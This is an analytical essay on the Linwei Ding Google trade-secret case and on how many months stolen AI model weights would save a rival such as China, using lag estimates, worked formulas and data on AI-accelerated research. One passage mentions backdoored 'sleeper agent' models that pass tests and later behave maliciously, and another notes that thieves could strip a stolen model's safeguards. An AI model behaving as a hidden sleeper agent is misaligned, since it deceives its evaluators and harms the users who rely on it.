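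According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the secrets covered:

- Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and the systems built around them;
- its systems based on GPUs, the more common type of AI chip;
- the software that lets the chips communicate and combines thousands of them into one supercomputer;
- SmartNIC, a network card that Google designed for fast communication inside its data centres.

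None of these categories includes model weights. The files described how Google's systems were built and worked, so they were closer to design documents than to a chip factory's process recipe. They could have helped a competent firm build a better computer for training models, but the firm would still have had to develop the models.

### What his company had built

Ding first agreed to become chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up. In early 2023 he and its chairman tried to raise $5–8 million to build a platform for training AI models, and planned to buy a large number of Nvidia chips. None of the investors they met in April put in money. One, Sinovation Ventures, said it needed more detail on how they would carry out the project to judge whether it was feasible.

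Ding then left Rongshu and in October 2023 incorporated his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. According to The Wire China, it had two full-time employees and one part-time. In his slides for an investors' event that November, he claimed to be one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build computing platforms with tens of thousands of chips. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a company document from the same month as saying of Google's platform that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

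The company had little else to show. It had a demonstration video of technology that prosecutors said was Google's, and a list of nine partners and prospective customers, some of them state-owned. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that Zhisuan developed a software platform to help train AI models. It is unclear whether anyone used the platform, and the trial coverage mentions no working cluster.

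MiraclePlus, the start-up programme that ran the event, normally pays $300,000 for 7 per cent of a company. The Wire China reports that MiraclePlus signed such an agreement with Ding, though the programme denies having invested. The $300,000 would have bought about ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, at about $30,000 each.

Google learned of the presentation in late December 2023 and suspended Ding's access within hours. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing.

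### The verdict and the sentence

In January 2026 the jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions for lack of evidence on that point and upheld the trade-secret convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He wrote that the evidence suggested only an intent "to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

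On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low for the offence, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. A large proven loss raises that range, as it would have in Su Bin's case, so the low range suggests that prosecutors had not proved that Google lost a large amount of money.

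Ding is appealing his conviction, and the Justice Department is appealing the espionage ruling. On 19 October the US State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related firms. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's AI achievements had "nothing to do with the so-called 'stealing of trade secrets'", according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

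### What the files could have saved

The theft probably saved nobody any time. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had passed the files to anyone, or that he had opened them after uploading them. Steve Novak, an expert witness, told the jury he found it "very implausible" that someone could replicate Google's system, or parts of it, from the 105 documents. Novak was testifying for the defence, but his view is consistent with the experience of Collins's laser builders, who failed when they worked from documents alone.

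A large Chinese company with its own engineers and thousands of chips might have gained more. The files on GPU clusters would have been the easiest to use, because many companies build such clusters from similar chips. The TPU files describe hardware that Google designed for itself, so a follower without TPUs would have had to adapt the ideas to other chips. One company that turned Ding down for a job raised a similar concern about Google's employees, telling his recruiter that they might not adapt well elsewhere because Google's systems were mostly developed in-house and highly integrated.

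Ding's own experience might still have been worth more than the files. When Rongshu's chairman asked whether Google's internal library was confidential, Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that a person's knowledge no longer was once they had left the job. A Chinese company could have hired him after he resigned and learned much of what he knew without taking any files.

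## How much time stolen model weights would save

There is no well-documented case of a follower using a leader's stolen weights. Any estimate of the time saved therefore has to be based on the stages of building a model and on models whose developers have released their weights publicly.

American politicians have asked for better evidence. On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' China committee, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI asking for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights, and for details of how the companies protected them. Alper noted in a Reuters report on the letters, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, that few such thefts have come to light. In April the Office of Senator Banks (2026) had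 published letters asking nine companies whether they could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models.

The nearest case since then is a pair of break-ins at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that criminals broke in twice and took datasets and other "AI-related data". UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing Bloomberg, adds that the data included some partially created AI models. Neither report mentions a leading laboratory's finished weights, and by mid-November none of Khanna's five companies had publicly confirmed losing any. This is weak evidence that none were stolen, because a company may not notice a theft or may prefer not to announce it.

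### What the file contains

The B-29s that landed at Vladivostok were finished products, but Tupolev still had to build every copy out of metal. A computer can duplicate a model's weights exactly, at almost no cost. Stealing the weights would therefore complete two of the six stages of a follower's programme, design and the prototype, as well as the copying part of production.

| Stage | What the weights provide | What the thief still needs |
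|---|---|---|
| Choosing a direction | Proof that an unreleased model works; little if the model is already public | Its own view of what to build next |
| Design | The finished result of training | Nothing, if it only wants to run this model |
| Prototype | A working model | Code to run it and enough chips for one copy |
| Series production | As many copies of the file as it wants | Chips for every copy it runs |
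| Reliable operation | The same behaviour as the original | Serving software, engineers and updates |
| Next generation | A base for further training, a teacher and a research assistant | Training secrets, data and computing power |

Tacit knowledge matters much less for stolen weights than it did for lasers or turbine blades. The physicists Collins studied failed because they did not know which details of a working laser mattered. Nobody fully understands why a model's billions of numbers work either, but a thief does not need to, because the copy contains all of them. Thieves also avoid the yield problem of chip factories, which can spoil a wafer at any of 600 steps, because a copied file is either identical to the original or visibly damaged.

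Running the model for many users requires both the weights and serving software. This software divides a large model among several chips, distributes incoming requests and keeps track of each conversation. The leader will have tuned it to its own hardware, which may include Google's or Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. A thief without those chips has to adapt the software or write its own. Many companies know how to do this work, but it adds to the absorption cost.

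The thief also cannot tell how the model will behave by inspecting its weights. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* mentions experiments in which researchers built "sleeper agent" models that looked harmless in tests and later behaved maliciously. The article cites them as a warning about Chinese sabotage of American systems, but a leader could in principle plant such a model for a thief, as the CIA planted faulty designs in the 1980s. A cautious government would test a stolen model at length before relying on it.

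Stolen weights are less useful for building the next generation of models than for running the present one, because they do not include the training data, the code or the results of failed experiments. The thief can still train the stolen model further on its own data and remove the model's safeguards. Having the weights also improves distillation, because the thief can see the probability of every possible next word, which outside customers usually cannot. It can also query the model as much as its chips allow, with no risk of having an account closed.

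### How quickly outsiders use open models

Firms' experience with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, suggests how long a thief would need to set up a stolen copy. In August 2026 the American legal-technology firm Harvey released Tenet, a model for legal work built on Kimi K3 from the Chinese firm Moonshot, according to Xinhua's *AI '통제 이탈' 논란 속...中 오픈웨이트 모델 존재감 부상* (2026). Press reports cited by Khanna (2026) in a letter to the Commerce Department were covering Kimi K3 by 17 July. Harvey therefore had between two and six weeks to adapt it, unless Moonshot had given it early access. Running the model without adapting it should take less time.

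Other firms use such models alongside closed ones. HaystackID's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test* reports that the delivery company DoorDash sends simpler code reviews to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and harder ones to an Anthropic model. Xinhua also reports that on 25 August open-weight models handled 54 per cent of the tokens on one American platform for developers. Xinhua is Chinese state media and has an interest in promoting these models, and one platform's customers are not typical of all users. But many companies can clearly run models they did not train.

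Criminals can use such models too. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the security firm CrowdStrike found hackers using a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

A month is therefore a reasonable estimate of how long a capable company with suitable chips would need to set up a model. A thief may need longer than Harvey did. Developers who publish weights usually supply code and instructions too, and choose formats that common chips can handle. A stolen model may come with none of this, and it may be much larger than any open one.

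### How far behind the followers are

The saving also depends on how soon the follower would have reached the same level by itself. Estimates of how far Chinese models lag American ones are fairly consistent. The Cipher Brief's article, from the first half of 2025, puts the lag at 7 to 10 months. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood cited others' estimates and said that people generally put it at about seven months. Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, says only that American systems are "at least several months ahead". 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, which has the newest figure, finds that the best Chinese models score about as well on dozens of tests as American ones did six and a half months earlier.

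In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated a lag of about four months for open-weight models from any country. This is shorter than the Chinese lag, which is odd because many of the best open models are Chinese, and a country's best model must be at least as good as its best open one. The difference probably reflects the choice of tests and dates more than a real gap between the two groups.

The lag for open models may diverge from the lag for Chinese models. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that China's commerce ministry has proposed restrictions on the overseas use of "world-leading" models. If the best Chinese models stay closed, open models will fall further behind even if China's capabilities do not change.

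All these estimates rely mainly on benchmarks, which developers can train for. A follower may match a leader's score and still do worse on ordinary work. If so, the real lag is longer than estimated and stolen weights are worth more.

### A worked example

The following example is illustrative. Let L be the lag in months between the leader's release of a model and the follower's reaching the same level. The leader finishes the model d months before releasing it, the thief takes a copy t months after it is finished, and setting up the copy takes a months. Counting from the day the leader finishes,

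T_own = d + L and T_copy = t + a

so the net saving is

S = L + d − a − t

A thief who takes the model on the day it is finished (t = 0) saves L + d − a, which is 6 months when L = 4, d = 3 and a = 1. The table also gives the result for a lag of 6.5 months, the latest estimate for China.

| Time of theft | Saving if L = 4 | Saving if L = 6.5 |
|---|---|---|
| On completion | 6 months | 8.5 months |
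| On the day of release | 3 months | 5.5 months |
| Four months after release | None | 1.5 months |

With the shorter lag, a follower that steals the weights four months after release saves no time, because its own model is ready by then and the stolen copy would take another month to set up.

Three months is a plausible figure for d. Anthropic had three unreleased models that finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The oldest had been finished for at least three months when this became public on 5 November. Some of that time goes into further training and safety tests, so a thief who took the model at the start would not get quite the same product as customers later do.

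Followers also hold models back before release. If the Chinese developer keeps its model for a month, it has the capability a month earlier than the published lag suggests, so stolen weights would save it a month less.

Successfully slowing a follower down increases its incentive to steal. The lag already includes whatever the follower gains from distillation, so if the leaders stopped distillation, L would rise and so would the value of stolen weights. Anthropic thinks that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could produce an American lead of 12 to 24 months. With the same d and a, theft on completion would save 14 to 26 months. Anthropic was arguing for those policies, so its range may be optimistic.

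### Fewer chips, fewer copies

A thief with far fewer chips than the leader can do far less with the same model. RAND's commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI models to employees, whose number depends on how many chips a country has. It gives the United States roughly ten times China's computing power, although the shares in its chart, 77 and 12 per cent, imply just over six times. 80,000 Hours puts the advantage at about 16 times in late 2026. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The Huawei figures compare one year's output of two firms, while the others compare everything each country can use, including chips that China has imported, smuggled or stockpiled.

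Suppose a research job takes 12 million hours of work by AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves. A leader with enough chips to run 100,000 agents at once finishes it in 120 hours, or five days. A thief with a tenth of the chips needs 50 days, and one with a sixteenth needs 80. A thief whose chips are also slower or harder to connect needs longer still. RAND estimates that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's best, with more electricity and more complicated engineering.

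The shortage hardly matters for a small job. A task of 100,000 agent-hours, such as searching one important program for security flaws, would take the thief ten hours. A military or intelligence service could therefore get most of the benefit of a stolen model with a modest number of chips, but a company hoping to serve hundreds of millions of customers could not. A company would also struggle to sell the model openly without revealing the theft.

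Stolen weights do ease the chip shortage in one respect, because the leader has already done the computing needed to train them. Epoch AI suggests that a new training run would take about three months for a follower that already knows the leader's methods. A thief can skip that training and use the chips to run the copy instead. Soviet factories got no such help from IBM's manuals, which contained no circuits.

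The thief could also distil the stolen model into a smaller one that needs fewer chips. A country short of chips could then use the full model for the hardest work and the smaller one for the rest. But small distilled models lose some of the original's abilities, particularly on tasks that need broad knowledge. The Cipher Brief's article therefore goes too far in arguing that distilling a stolen model, which it calls "take and transfer", would let Chinese developers get around American chip controls.

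### Stealing more than once

A thief that steals a model once, when it is completed, gets the model six months before the thief's own research would have produced an equivalent. The copy goes out of date during those months. Anthropic finished three models in about four months in 2026, so a thief that took only the first would have been two models behind by the end of that period.

If the thief takes every new model as soon as it is finished, it stays about one month behind the leader's newest internal model. Without theft it would be seven months behind, three because the leader holds models back before release and four because the thief lags behind released models. Repeated thefts maintain this six-month gain but do not add to it, so even after ten thefts the thief is only six months ahead of where it would otherwise be.

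Regular theft may also weaken the follower's own research. Glitz and Meyersson found that East German industries applied for fewer patents after receiving more stolen information. Suppose a follower relies on stolen models for several years, and its own research goes from 4 months behind the leader to 10. Each theft then appears to save 12 months, but 6 of those months only make up for the research the follower neglected. If the leader then improves its security and the thefts stop, the follower is further behind than when it began stealing.

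### Whether the copy speeds up the next model

So far the example includes only the saving on one model. If the stolen model can do AI research, it could also help the thief build its next model sooner, but this saving is the hardest to estimate. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which uses its own models for AI research.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had greatly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version and called it plausible that the overall speed-up was more than double. METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models, read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found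 it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Newer measurements have overtaken the August statement. METR's staff worked inside the company for eleven weeks and published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the details:

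- On Anthropic's own index, which combines many benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- METR would not rule out a true figure of 1.3 or 3, partly because the index covers tasks that are easy to check.
- METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, and calls this number very uncertain.

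Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold, which is that AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) points out that the company based this on the models it expects to build. Anthropic did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

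A thief would probably get only part of this speed-up. Anthropic's staff told METR that they mostly use the models as assistants, so the gain depends on having good researchers. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest internal model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence. The company as a whole has sped up far less.

An earlier calculation by METR (2026) helps to explain the difference. If researchers spent a share β of their time on coding before they had AI, and AI multiplies their output of code by M, one simple model gives

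speed-up = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the speed-up is 2.8, because the rest of the work limits it. β would be smaller for a thief whose researchers mostly wait for chips to run experiments. At β = 0.25, the same eightfold rise in code gives a speed-up of only 1.7. Epoch AI finds that AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, so a thief would also have to choose between running the stolen assistant and testing its suggestions. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress in the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. The same may not be true of a company with a tenth of Anthropic's chips, since Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

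The follower will already be using AI, either its own or a leader's model that it pays for, so the theft saves only the extra time that the stolen model saves beyond that. In an invented example, the follower's existing AI makes its research 1.3 times as fast as unaided work, and the stolen model makes it 1.6 times as fast. Without the theft, the follower would have had an equivalent model six months later. In those six months, it completes 9.6 months' worth of unaided research instead of 7.8. The extra 1.8 months' worth would have taken about six weeks at its old pace, so its next model arrives about six weeks early. If the stolen model could do most of the research itself and made it 5 times as fast as unaided work, the same calculation would give a saving of 17 months.

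Current models are closer to the first case. Even in the second, the thief might not catch up, because the leader has the same model and more chips to run it on. The thief would save time but still fall further behind, as East Germany's electronics industry did.

The leader's acceleration also affects L. If the leader works at twice its old pace for a year, it makes 24 months of progress at the old rate. A follower that starts 4 months behind and keeps to the old rate needs 28 months to reach the same point, so its lag grows from 4 months to 16. Weights stolen then would save far more time than weights stolen now. Published lags have not grown like this, perhaps because followers are also speeding up, or because much of the acceleration is in models the public has not seen. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes a comment by the forecaster Peter Wildeford,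 who argues that the acceleration is visible only when unreleased models are included.

Anthropic's behaviour suggests that the methods behind this progress would be valuable to a rival separately from the weights. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping "other AI developers" go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said that publishing what drives the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also admitted that the material was commercially sensitive, and a company has other reasons to keep such data private. Still, there would be little point in protecting the methods too if the weights contained everything a follower needed.

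### An erased lead or an ageing copy

Khanna makes the most alarming claim, writing to the five companies that Chinese theft of an advanced model's weights could instantly wipe out the American lead. The Cipher Brief's article says stolen internal models could help China build its next generation of models and reach lasting parity.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agrees that theft would remove much of the US lead. In early 2025, in *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, he expected China to steal the key early models, including some that could replace human experts. The United States and China would then differ mainly in computing power, in how quickly they adapted the models and in how well they used them. He thought computing power would matter most, partly because the AI systems could help with the other two.

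RAND's commentary emphasises chips even more. It argues that matching an American model for a time is not "strategically decisive", because the United States can run many more copies and do more research with them. Anthropic and Epoch AI also treat computing power as the main limit on Chinese companies. None of the three was writing about stolen weights, but a shortage of chips limits how much a country can use a model, however it obtained the model. Epoch AI also notes that while followers work to reproduce one advance, the leaders move on to the next, and this applies to stolen weights too.

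Much of this disagreement is about what "the lead" means. If it means having the best model, stealing that model as soon as it is finished could erase the lead in about a month, and Khanna is right. The leader would regain it by finishing its next model, which at Anthropic's recent rate might be only a few weeks later. If the lead means how much more work a country can do with AI, stealing the weights would leave most of it in place.

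For current models, RAND's side has the better evidence, because the estimated savings are in months and depend on the thief acting early. That could change if a stolen model could do most of the research needed to build its successor. Greenblatt was considering models that multiply research labour tenfold, far more than METR measured. But he had also expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi, and METR's central estimate is already well above that.
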